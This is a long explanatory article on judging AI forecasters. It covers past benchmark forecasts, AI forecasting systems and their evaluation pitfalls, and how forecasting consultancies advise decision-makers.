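| MMLU (general and specialist knowledge) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the crowd's 90% ranges. Accuracy on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened, and the crowd had not expected it to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had thought even that was too optimistic. Progress was slower than expected on only one benchmark, which measured robustness. He found this worrying because it suggested that safety was lagging behind capability.

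The MATH result was partly luck. The 50.3% came from a paper on a model called Minerva that appeared on the day the question resolved. Had it appeared a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, and the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high, even though the crowd would have understood AI no better. This is a good reason to look at results for several dates before praising or blaming anyone for a single result.

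Small prizes may have contributed to the misses. Each benchmark had a pool of $5,000 for all four years, or about $20 per participant for each yearly question. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and an interest in AI, for a forecast of the MATH score in 2026. The group had given only about a 25% chance that the 2026 score would be higher than the one AI reached in June 2022.

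The website limited how wide a distribution participants could enter, which may have made the forecasts look worse than they were. Lifland, a participant, guessed there was a 40% chance that a better interface would have brought the MMLU result inside his own 90% range. But he called his MATH forecast "quite poor" and thought the result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even with a better interface.

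A year later, *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared more groups. The best MATH score had risen to 69.6% and the best MMLU score to 86.4%. Steinhardt had published forecasts in July 2022, and the results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, respectively, well within the range he expected. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH roughly right but missed badly on MMLU again, although they had an extra month of information and Steinhardt had publicly warned that their median was too low.

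He ranked the Metaculus crowd and himself first, followed by the AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the tournament's superforecasters and finally Hypermind. The middle of this ranking is less certain than the ends because the tournament had asked about 2024 rather than 2023, so he judged its forecasts partly by how well they agreed with Metaculus's forecasts for 2024 at the time of his comparison. He also acknowledged that the whole comparison rested on two benchmarks.

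Steinhardt's most unusual step was to check his reasons. He had listed in advance the improvements that might raise the MATH score and roughly how much each would add, and most of them happened. He had forgotten that the next models would train on more data, and that a new model could be worse than the old one in some respects. The new record-holder had trained on far less mathematical text than Minerva, which he thought lowered its score by about one point. A client learns more from this check than from the two percentiles, because a forecaster who is right for the wrong reasons will probably not keep forecasting well.

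The comments under his review show two other problems with such contests: inside information and unclear question wording. One participant had known GPT-4's MMLU result months before the public and had decided not to forecast on it. Someone less scrupulous could have used that kind of knowledge to build an excellent record. Other commenters argued about whether to count a MATH score of 84.3% from a version of GPT-4 that could run code. One pointed out that the human scores came from people without calculators, and another saw nothing in the question that ruled out such tools.

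### The Metaculus AI Progress tournament

Open Philanthropy paid for a wider set of questions on Metaculus and also ran them on Hypermind under a $121,124 contract, according to Good Ventures' *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* (2021). The questions covered benchmarks, computing hardware, the number of research papers, and economic measures such as the value of technology companies. Javier Prieto of Open Philanthropy analysed the results. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved clearly.

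Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that forecasters had no overall tendency to expect too much or too little, because two errors cancelled out. They underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and research papers. They perhaps also slightly overestimated the economic measures.

One interpretation is that AI was improving quickly on tests while its effects on the world lagged behind. Prieto was wary of this interpretation because some of the other measures had little to do with AI. A ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, for instance, mostly includes machines for scientific simulations. The number of new papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions had also resolved before or shortly after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

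The forecasts only narrowly beat a guess that treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely. Prieto used a version of the logarithmic score in which such a guess scores zero and higher is better. The forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus, and about 30% did worse than the guess. When the crowd was too optimistic, it was usually by a lot, with the result below the bottom tenth of its range.

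This tournament had prize money, which makes it harder to blame poor forecasts on a lack of incentives. But a mix of top forecasters and AI safety experts had an average score of 1.77 on a smaller set of AI questions from 2019 and 2020. That group may have been better at forecasting, or its questions may have been easier. We can't tell which from the scores, because nobody gave both groups the same questions.

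### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 about what AI would do in 2025 (*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025). The respondents came mainly through social media and a newsletter. Most were early in an AI career, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were far from typical of the public or of AI researchers.

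Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, Cybench whether it can complete tasks from hacking competitions, and OSWorld whether it can do simple jobs on a computer.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
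| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (human experts score 1) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

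Most of the benchmark forecasts were good, but the closest match, on FrontierMath, was partly an accident. The 24% that respondents saw came from OpenAI's own test of o3, while the final score came from Epoch AI, whose test had given o3 less than 19%. Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast error. OSWorld's maintainers had also replaced or altered most of its tasks during the year.

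Revenue was the biggest surprise. The survey's starting figure was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, which was out of date. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. For each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the answer, which is close to the ideal 80%. For revenue, only 58% did, so respondents were both wrong about revenue and too confident in their forecasts of it.

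The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The forecasts' average Brier score was about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to prove anything. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

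Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey, but she judged that her forecasts had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. For 2026 she wrote down ten less tidy predictions, in pairs. Each pair had one task she thought AI had an 80% chance of doing by December and a harder one she gave a 20% chance. The tasks included winning a video game, planning a wedding and solving the hardest problem in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

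In August, she reviewed them in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) and felt that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She counted two of the easier tasks as clearly done and a third as probably done. One of the harder ones, writing a publishable mathematics paper, was arguable. Spreading her predicted chances evenly over the year would give about three of the five easier tasks and fewer than one of the harder ones by then, so the count supports her view only if she had expected most of the successes late in the year. That is plausible, since models keep improving.

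Cotra graded her own forecasts with the help of two AI models, which gave different answers on whether an AI system had ever organised a child's birthday party. Scoring her forecast of software time horizons didn't require that kind of judgement, and by March she was already calling it much too conservative.

### Better forecasters or easier questions

AI forecasts seem to have improved since 2021. In Steinhardt's first year, the median forecast predicted 13% of the actual rise in scores on MATH and 41% on MMLU. In the 2025 survey, it predicted 57% of the rise on Cybench, 74% on OSWorld and 98% on FrontierMath. Forecasters expected more progress on SWE-bench Verified than there was.

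At least one participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament cited Steinhardt's first results as a warning against underestimating progress. By 2025 forecasters also had years of scores to extrapolate from, whereas in 2021 there were hardly any results on MATH.

The timing of o3 suggests that much of the improvement came from better information. In the same survey, people who forecast FrontierMath before OpenAI announced the model had a median about 30% below the final result. Those who answered after the announcement, a few weeks later, overreacted to it, but their median was closer, at about 10% too high. They made up two-thirds of the respondents on the leaderboard. In Steinhardt's first year, the equivalent jump on MATH came at the end, too late for anyone to use it.

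Nobody has given the same forecasters comparable questions every year and scored them against a fixed rule, such as extending the trend. That test would separate skill from the effect of easier questions. Forecasts of time horizons for 2026 suggest that forecasters still tend to underestimate AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that by May, AI had nearly reached the level its panel forecast for the whole year.

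### From next year to 2040

Clients mostly want to know whether someone with a good record of forecasting a year ahead can be trusted about the distant future. The evidence on this is thin. Prieto found that forecasts were about as accurate two years ahead as they were less than one year ahead, but two years is still a short horizon.

In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later were almost equally accurate in forecasting benchmark scores. The first group's accuracy is therefore no reason to prefer the earlier date, though AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* remarks that accurate benchmark forecasts from a group with a median of 2030 would "naively" suggest that 2030 is on track. The two groups may agree about benchmark scores but disagree about how much those scores matter.

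The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found no link between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risk in its tournament. Short-term skill may still carry over to long-term forecasts, because the participants were all fairly capable and a score based on 38 questions contains a lot of luck, which would hide a real link. For now, though, a client can't use a forecaster's good short-term record to decide which side of the argument about 2040 to believe.

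Success at short-term forecasts still has some value. A forecaster who is repeatedly wrong about chip supply or spending has a poor basis for predicting when AGI will arrive. Metaculus said in its study that getting such things right is necessary for reliable forecasts but may not be sufficient.

### Checking a forecaster's record

Someone who has to judge a forecaster, for a job or before paying for advice, can learn a good deal from these checks:

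1. **Ask for every forecast.** Ten successes mean little if the forecaster made 60 predictions and chose which ones to show. The list should include questions that became void.
2. **Look at the dates.** A forecast from January 2025 may look better than one from December 2024 only because o3 came out in between. Public posts with a date are more reliable than memories.
3. **Count the separate surprises.** If one new model settled eight of the questions, treat them as closer to one result than to eight.
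4. **Compare like with like.** Find out how other people did on the same questions, and how well a simple trend line would have done. A Brier score of 0.15 is impressive on close questions and poor on questions with an obvious answer.
5. **Split the record by subject.** Someone who is good at predicting benchmark scores may be bad at predicting revenue, as most respondents were in 2025.
6. **Check the ranges.** Of the results, about 80% should fall inside the forecaster's 80% ranges. If they all do, the ranges are probably too wide to be much use.
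7. **Find out who decided the answers.** Lifland stayed anonymous on the 2025 leaderboard because he was in charge of resolving the questions and choosing the scoring method. Forecasters who grade themselves should at least publish the evidence, so that others can disagree.
8. **Ask about inside information.** An employee of an AI company may have known some of the answers.
9. **Read the reasons.** Pick two successes and two failures, and see whether events unfolded in the way the forecaster had described beforehand.
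10. **See how the forecasts changed.** On questions with a deadline, the probability should have drifted down in quiet periods. A line that stays flat for months and then jumps suggests that the forecaster was only following the news.

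## Using AI systems to make the forecasts

AI forecasting systems now answer many short-range questions about as accurately as good human forecasters, within minutes and for a few dollars. There is much less evidence on how well they predict other things clients ask of people who forecast AI, such as the effects of a law, the state of the world in 2040 or the speed of AI progress.

### How a system reaches a probability

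Most systems combine an ordinary language model with a program that runs it through a series of research steps. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of FutureSearch's system. The blogger asked how likely the US rate of colds and similar infections was to halve by 2040, after some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end them.

The system used three subagents, copies of a model that each research part of the question. In five minutes it gathered 212 sources and put the chance at 7%, at a cost of $8. Its main reason was that several things would all have to go right. Vaccine researchers had failed for 50 years, the project's own schedule left little time for trials and approval, and few people would keep using a nasal spray to avoid a mild illness. It also wrote that the United States does not routinely count colds, so a fall would be hard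 to demonstrate.

The point about counting is questionable, because poor data make it harder to show that colds have halved but don't make it less likely to happen. If the system lowered its estimate for this reason, the 7% partly reflects how hard it would be to show that colds had halved.

Preseen, a competitor, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the wording. The similar answers suggest that none of the three made a large error. But the forecasts may all be based on the same published research, and nobody can check them until 2040.

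The simple systems that Metaculus runs for comparison show the basic steps:

1. A search tool collects recent news about the question.
2. The model receives this news, today's date and the rules for resolving the question.
3. It writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one way each answer could come about.
4. It gives a probability, after a reminder that the world usually changes slowly.
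5. The program repeats the forecast five times and submits a combination of the results.

Asking what happens if nothing changes is a rough substitute for a base rate. More elaborate systems look up how often similar events have happened. They also combine different models, because five runs of one model can all make the same mistake. Taking the median of the runs reduces the effect of one odd answer, but not of a false news report that all five used.

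### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasting systems, has two kinds of question. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A program generates dataset questions from statistical series, such as share prices and counts of armed clashes. All the questions are about the future, so a model cannot have memorised the answers.

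In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from the company Cassi AI. If its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. These tests could easily miss a small real difference, and the institute wrote that the results fitted parity better than superiority.

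The superforecasters, who made their forecasts in July 2024, also answered different questions from the AI systems, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compares the results. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 on questions where the market price scored 0.100, so they beat it by 0.017. Cassi AI's system beat the price by 0.022 on its own set of questions. The margins of error overlap almost completely, so the order could easily reverse.

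Forecasters could see a market price when they answered, so their scores alone don't show how much the systems added to it. ForecastBench uses a scale where answering 50% every time earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. The institute's own simple systems scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. Dominus calculated that submitting the price unchanged would have earned 70.9, and that 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better. The calculation appeared in a forum post without formal review, but Dominus published the method and code.

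Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters mostly worked alone, though they normally work in teams, and that they barely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome. But the institute agrees that a comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions. An AI system only matched the market, and its written reasons showed that it relied heavily on market prices. A system that mostly repeats those prices adds little for a client who can look them up. Superforecasters were more confident than the market that a cut was coming in September 2025, and they were right.

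### Results from Metaculus

Metaculus avoids relying on an old human baseline by recruiting ten of its Pro Forecasters each season. In spring 2026, they answered 99 of the questions given to the AI systems, or "bots". The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had an hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions, then compared their combined forecast with the Pros' combined forecast.

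For an event that happens, the bots' score is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability). If the Pros gave such an event a 60% chance and the bots gave it 49%, the bots would score about −20, which was their average in the second quarter of 2025. Their average rose to −1.25 in spring 2026, and on 1 December *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that it had reached −0.26. That lead for the Pros was far too small to distinguish from chance, though this doesn't prove that the teams were equally good.

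In the summer results, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot individually, but Pros took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Combining more bots did not help once weak ones were included, and a team of all 274 scored −12.

In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass its Pro Forecasters by mid-2027, based on a leaderboard of well-known models that all use a standard prompt. Specialised systems have already roughly matched the Pros, but the best standard-prompt bot finished only 18th in the spring tournament. It is still unclear whether the standard-prompt models will pass the Pros by mid-2027.

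The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest in which people and AI systems compete directly. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won it for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system and estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had raised over $15 million between them. In July, Metaculus forecasters had given a bot a 15% chance of winning that season.

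### Why a good result can mislead

Two weeks before the Cup ended, Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote in his newsletter, Telling the Future (2026), that AI's recent tournament successes were like results in exhibition matches, where the players may not be the best available or trying their hardest. The same could be true of the Cup, where anyone can enter and the human competitors shared a prize of only $5,000. Luck also matters a great deal, because a season has only about fifty questions. Only two of the people who finished in the spring Cup's top ten were in the top ten again partway through the summer.

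Ranking many systems also rewards gambling. Suppose ten questions all depend on whether a parliament passes one bill, which has an even chance. A system that answers 50% on all ten gets a Brier score of 0.25. One that answers 95% gets 0.0025 if the bill passes and 0.9025 if it fails, for a much worse average of 0.45. But it has a 50% chance of an almost perfect score, so if a hundred systems compete, the winner may well be one that gambled and got lucky. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn of this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, and also of systems that appear to match human forecasters because they copied their forecasts.

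Paleka and colleagues' other main warning is about testing systems on past events. Waiting for questions to resolve is slow, so developers often ask a system about events that have already happened and try to hide the outcome. Suppose a developer in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to be 100. The developer must already know the answer to grade the response, and she would not have turned 100 until 2026, so a system can work out that the answer is "no" without forecasting anything. Search tools can also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and excluded pages from after 2018, the results still prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic.

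ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests avoid these leaks because they use unresolved questions. But their mix of subjects may differ from a client's. In one set of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, about half came from a single database of armed conflicts.

Trading profits are also hard to interpret. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. But a system can bet on hundreds of markets a week, so the profit may have come as much from speed as from better judgement. Traders who lost money also have less reason to talk about it.

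### Laws, causes and distant dates

AI systems have struggled with conditional questions, such as what will happen if a law passes. About a year before Astral Codex Ten reported on the subject, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Its researchers thought the systems had improved but were still worse than top superforecasters. The researchers were preparing a new test.

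Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a client who wants to know what a law would *cause*. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious AI accident this year. The chance that parliament passes a safety law is 60% if the accident happens and 5% if it doesn't. Without the law, the chance of an accident next year is 40% if there was one this year and 10% if there wasn't. The law would cut either risk by a quarter.

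In this example, the law cuts the chance of an accident next year by a quarter, from 40% to 30% if there has already been an accident and from 10% to 7.5% if there hasn't. But parliament usually passes the law after an accident, when the risk is already higher. The overall chance of an accident next year is therefore 24% if the law passes and 13% if it doesn't, which makes the law seem to increase the risk. To see its real effect, a forecaster has to compare cases with the same accident history.

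An AI system can make many more of these comparisons than a person. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel. At least one company is trying something like this, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. These forecasts are hard to test because history happens only once, either with the law or without it. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore testing systems on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

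Forecasts of AI progress have a poor record, whether they come from people or from AI systems. One failure, according to Astral Codex Ten, was a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems, that year. Some experts think this and similar misses amount to one large mistake, since different AI abilities tend to improve together. Others suspect that starting from historical base rates works badly for AI. The institute's researchers say that telling a system to assume fast progress doesn't solve the problem, because the system gives higher numbers on every question about AI without working out what fast progress would imply.

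AI systems' long-range forecasts are almost untested. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the British start-up Mantic, believes people still forecast better over periods of years, but competent AI systems are too new for anyone to have checked. When Astral Codex Ten's author asked about a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by monitoring data centres, FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. People in his movement were putting money and effort into such a treaty. He kept his own view, arguing that the question was unlike those the systems were known to answer well, though he admitted it looked bad to reject their forecasts the first time they contradicted his view.

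The systems will give probabilities for such questions anyway. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania describes trying Metaculus's Autocast tool on whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. A user can get a probability for that or for an election next month, but only near-term forecasts like the election one have a track record.

### What an AI forecaster can delegate

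No published test covers the whole job of an AI forecaster, so how to divide the work between people and AI systems is partly inference. A system can draft forecasting questions, and some can already think of questions and answer them, according to Mantic's co-founder in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. A person still has to check whether the answer would help the client and whether the rules cover edge cases. Wording mistakes often show only when it is time to resolve a question. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring tournament. Forecasters could catch some mistakes earlier by giving a draft to several systems and comparing their reasons, because an ambiguous question will lead the systems to describe different events.

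When the client wants to know what experts think, an AI system can summarise their reasons and combine their estimates, but it cannot replace the experts. Organisers also need to ask whether panelists used AI. Riviere says he treats his firm's system like another professional forecaster. If everyone on a panel consults the same system, 20 estimates may contain little more information than one. Estimates that suddenly bunch together, with similar wording in the reasons, would be a sign of this.

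Collecting data for trends is easier to hand over to AI systems. Preseen's system has read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian PDFs and monitored Vatican newsletters for the pope's travel plans. But AI systems can't open every web page a person can, and a missing source may go unnoticed. A researcher should check the data points that most affect the trend line against their original sources. A wrong unit will usually put a point far from the line, but a plausible wrong number won't stand out, so a random sample is worth checking too.

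An AI system can write the simulation and rerun it with different assumptions. The forecaster is still responsible for those assumptions and should test the model on the past as well as the future. A critic found a mistake in the AI 2027 timeline model by running it backwards, and the same test would work on code written by AI.

For an ordinary question about the next few months, a system's probability is a good first estimate. De Neufville warns that systems sometimes misapply probability and are sometimes too confident. A forecaster can catch some of these mistakes before the question resolves. The chances of "yes" and "no" should add up to 100%, and an event can't be more likely to happen by 2028 than by 2030. The forecaster should also compare the answer with any market price, since an answer copied from the market isn't an independent estimate.

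AI systems can also score forecasts, but they make mistakes about what happened. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% when software settled questions by searching the web, which would mean 3 to 15 wrong answers in a set of 300. If the software records that an event happened when forecasters had given it a 1% chance, a person should check the result. Errors that make a forecast look good are harder to spot, so a person should also check some of the forecasts that seem correct.

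A system can also draft a brief for a client. But de Neufville thinks producing accurate forecasts may now be easier than working out how to use them, and the system has only the information someone has given it about the client's decision. If the brief addresses the wrong question, the first sign may be that the client ignores it.

While the evidence is limited, people can make human and AI forecasts side by side. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lets readers compare forecasts from experts, the Metaculus crowd and three companies' AI systems, and includes the AI systems' reasons. A research group that did this for its own questions would gradually learn which questions it could safely delegate to AI.

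### Contract work and the effect on jobs

AI developers now pay skilled forecasters to help improve the systems. The superforecaster contract that Mercor advertised was for an unnamed leading AI company. Contractors would make and explain forecasts, advise on prompts and scoring, and help compare AI forecasts with human ones.

The *Research Contractor* role at FutureSearch pays $75 to $125 an hour for building tasks used to train and test leading AI models. The work requires careful research, such as tracing a claim to its original source, but the listed requirements do not include a forecasting record. The contract lasts a month at about 20 hours a week, which would pay roughly $6,000 to $10,000 in total. FutureSearch may extend it or turn it into a full-time job.

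Testing AI systems also creates some work. Metaculus needs Pro Forecasters as a human baseline every season, and the Forecasting Research Institute needs superforecasters for its new round. Developers can also compete for prizes, including $50,000 in the spring bot tournament. Seven of the top ten entrants there were hobbyists, so building a good system may be a realistic way for an outsider to get noticed.

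There is very little evidence of lost jobs. FutureSearch employs a human superforecaster, Tom Liptay, and its co-founder Dan Schwarz told the news agency AFP that Liptay knows "he's not secure in his job" in the medium term. This is a prediction about one person's job by someone who sells AI forecasts, and it doesn't show that any employer has cut a post. Good Judgment's use of AI, from question writing to reports, and Riviere's work at Mantic are better evidence that the work is changing.

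Panels that sell probabilities on short-range questions are probably the most exposed to competition from AI. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charged $8 for its estimate about colds. Research jobs are probably safer for now, since they involve collecting data, designing studies and forecasting AI itself. But employers may need fewer junior staff if an AI system can extract figures from papers, which was the main duty of a data analyst job that Epoch AI once advertised.

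## Advising decision-makers and staying independent

A forecast can change a decision only if it reaches the right person in time and in a form they can use. Epoch AI's consultations are the best-documented example of how forecasters try to achieve this. The table shows what Epoch AI offers its clients.

| Service | Delivery | A question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Query on Slack | Within a day | Is a company's stated training cost credible? |
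| Brief on a new model | A few days after the release | Is the model better than the trend would suggest? |
| Private call | One hour, at four working days' notice | What does a newly announced data centre mean for our plans? |
| Long report | Agreed with the client | How much electricity will AI need in 2030? |

Clients who need regular help can pay Epoch AI a retainer. To answer a question within a day, the staff have to rely mostly on data they already have, so the fast service depends on years of slower public research. A long report leaves time to collect new data, but the client may have to decide before the report is finished.

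Epoch AI prefers projects that lead to something public. When Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and the funder Sentinel Bio commissioned work, Epoch AI gave them short private reports and made the data public. Advice to governments on sensitive subjects may stay entirely private. Epoch AI tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that its donors don't subsidise its clients.

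Other forecasters rely on intermediaries. *Powerful Predictions* quotes one group that aims its research at "wonk-y folks" in think tanks, companies and government and does not work directly with policymakers. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* argues that ideas get lost when one organisation hands them to another, and that giving decision-makers a finished product avoids much of the delay. Its author ran a contest that gave entrants five forecasts and a four-page template and asked them to advise a named political leader. Judges with policy experience graded the 29 papers submitted, and the author planned to take the best ones to officials. The contest therefore shows that people can turn forecasts into advice, but not yet that anyone followed it.

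### What a usable answer contains

Suppose an electricity regulator must decide by September whether to approve a $30 million substation. An AI company has announced a 1,000-megawatt data centre nearby, and the existing lines can supply 500 megawatts. In March the regulator asks a forecaster how much power the site will need at the end of 2028. A good answer might read like this (all the figures are invented):

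> We estimate about 600 megawatts, with an 80% chance that the figure will be between 350 and 900 and a 70% chance that it will exceed 500. At the same stage, the company's four earlier sites used between 45% and 80% of their announced power, and 60% on average. The company says it is building faster this time, but we have ignored this because it said the same about two of the earlier sites. Our estimate would change depending on whether the company orders a second set of transformers by the end of June, which it must do to install them in time. We think there is a two-in-three chance that it will. The chance of exceeding 500 megawatts rises to 85% if it does and falls to 40% if it doesn't. We wrote this on 10 March and will send a revised estimate in July.

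The 70% chance of a power shortage is more useful to the regulator than the 600-megawatt figure. If a shortage would cost $50 million, the expected loss without the substation is 70% of that, or $35 million, which is more than the $30 million the substation costs. She should approve it if the chance of a shortage is above 60%.

The third paragraph could save her money. If the company has not ordered the transformers by July, the expected loss falls to $20 million, so the substation is no longer worth building. Her deadline is in September, so waiting costs her nothing and has a one-in-three chance of saving her $10 million.

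A promise to revise advice also matters because clients can't take revisions for granted. Under Epoch AI's *Consultation General Terms and Conditions*, its staff have no duty to update their advice when circumstances change. The terms also say that no consultation is meant as the basis for a decision, and that clients have no right to rely on one. That clause is there to prevent lawsuits, though it is odd for an organisation whose stated mission includes supporting informed decisions. Clients also may not mention Epoch AI or its advice publicly without written permission, which is one reason outsiders hear so little about how clients used the advice.

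### Evidence that forecasts change decisions

Even good probabilities can leave a client unsure what to do. Dan Schwarz, who built an internal prediction market at Google, recalled that when he showed forecasts to senior people, they often glanced at the chart of past accuracy, nodded and asked how they were supposed to use the number. This happened even when he had picked questions he thought were highly relevant to them.

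Schwarz gave Google DeepMind as an example of a client that wanted more than numbers. By his account, it hired forecasters from the Swift Centre although it already had Metaculus forecasts on the same topics and access to a large internal prediction market. He concluded that the company wanted the reasons behind the forecasts. It may also have wanted to ask confidential questions or cross-examine the forecasters. Schwarz has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because his own company sells forecasts with written reasons. He also didn't report what DeepMind did with the advice, so the case is evidence only of demand for it. GovAI, a think tank on AI governance, also reported growing numbers of requests for expert input in 2025 from governments and from AI companies writing safety policies.

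The clearest public case of influence is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which its chief executive, Josh Rosenberg, said affected the funder Open Philanthropy. He described the case in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* (2026), a reply to a critic. Participants had predicted that AI would soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks, and their forecasts showed that this progress would not settle their disagreements about AI's effects. Open Philanthropy later invited proposals for better benchmarks and cited the tournament in its public call. Rosenberg was told that the tournament had contributed to the decision.

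The citation makes this account more credible than most. The foundation might still have made the same decision without the forecasts, since many researchers could see that models were outgrowing the tests. The case also shows that a forecast can be useful without being very accurate. The participants underestimated AI progress, but even the progress they predicted was enough to suggest that the foundation needed harder tests.

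Rosenberg's other examples are harder to check because most of the details are confidential. He wrote that the institute had informed AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company will adopt as its models become more capable. He also wrote that it had advised senior US national security officials, who were interested in its results on AI forecasting systems, and had given presentations to the Congressional Budget Office and the British technology department. Such presentations may not change what officials decide.

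One commenter thought the companies' scaling policies were poor and suspected that the institute had made them worse, because the commenter believed superforecasters gave AI only a 1% chance of causing extinction. The 1% was their forecast for extinction from any cause, and they gave 0.38% for AI alone. Rosenberg replied that the institute's work on the policies had mostly been about biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists had roughly agreed so far.

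The institute shows its confidential cases to its funders and asks them to judge how valuable the work was. This is better than no check, but the funders chose to pay for the work and may be inclined to think it succeeded. For outsiders, the institute has set targets for prominent citations, and the *International AI Safety Report* and several newspapers have already cited its work. Citations show that a forecast has entered a debate, which is much weaker evidence of its value than a changed decision.

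The economist Eva Vivalt, who runs a platform for forecasts of social science results, offered to help estimate the total effect. She was confident that she and her colleagues could name organisations that were interested in forecasts and together spent more than $100 billion a year. But she expected the vast majority to do nothing substantive with the forecasts. She knew of no randomised trial of whether forecasts improve decisions, though she was working on one. A simpler first step would be for clients to write down their plans before and after reading a forecast.

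### Whether forecasting is wasted effort

A forecast can be accurate and still not be worth the effort. A forum user called Emrik raised this concern in November 2022 in a post titled *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?*, which responded to the Future Fund's prize for changing its views on AI. Emrik worried that such large prizes would draw people away from trying to make AI safe, and pointed out that someone could predict everything about AGI perfectly without making it any safer.

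Emrik based one argument on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a system gains when one part gets faster. If a research team spends a tenth of its time working out what to do, instant and perfect forecasts would let it finish at most 10% sooner. But forecasts are also meant to improve the team's choice of project. If they show that the team is working on the wrong problem, they affect the value of the other nine-tenths of its time too.

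Emrik's better argument was that new forecasts rarely change researchers' choices between approaches to AI safety. Researchers choose mainly by judging which approaches are technically plausible, and they learn most about that by trying them. On this view, a forecast is wasted if no likely result would change what anyone does.

Suppose a funder can either pay for a long training programme for researchers or make immediate grants. The programme does $10 million worth of good if powerful AI arrives late, but only $2 million worth if it arrives early. The grants do $6 million worth either way. The programme is the better choice unless the chance of early arrival is above 50%, and the funder currently puts it at 20%.

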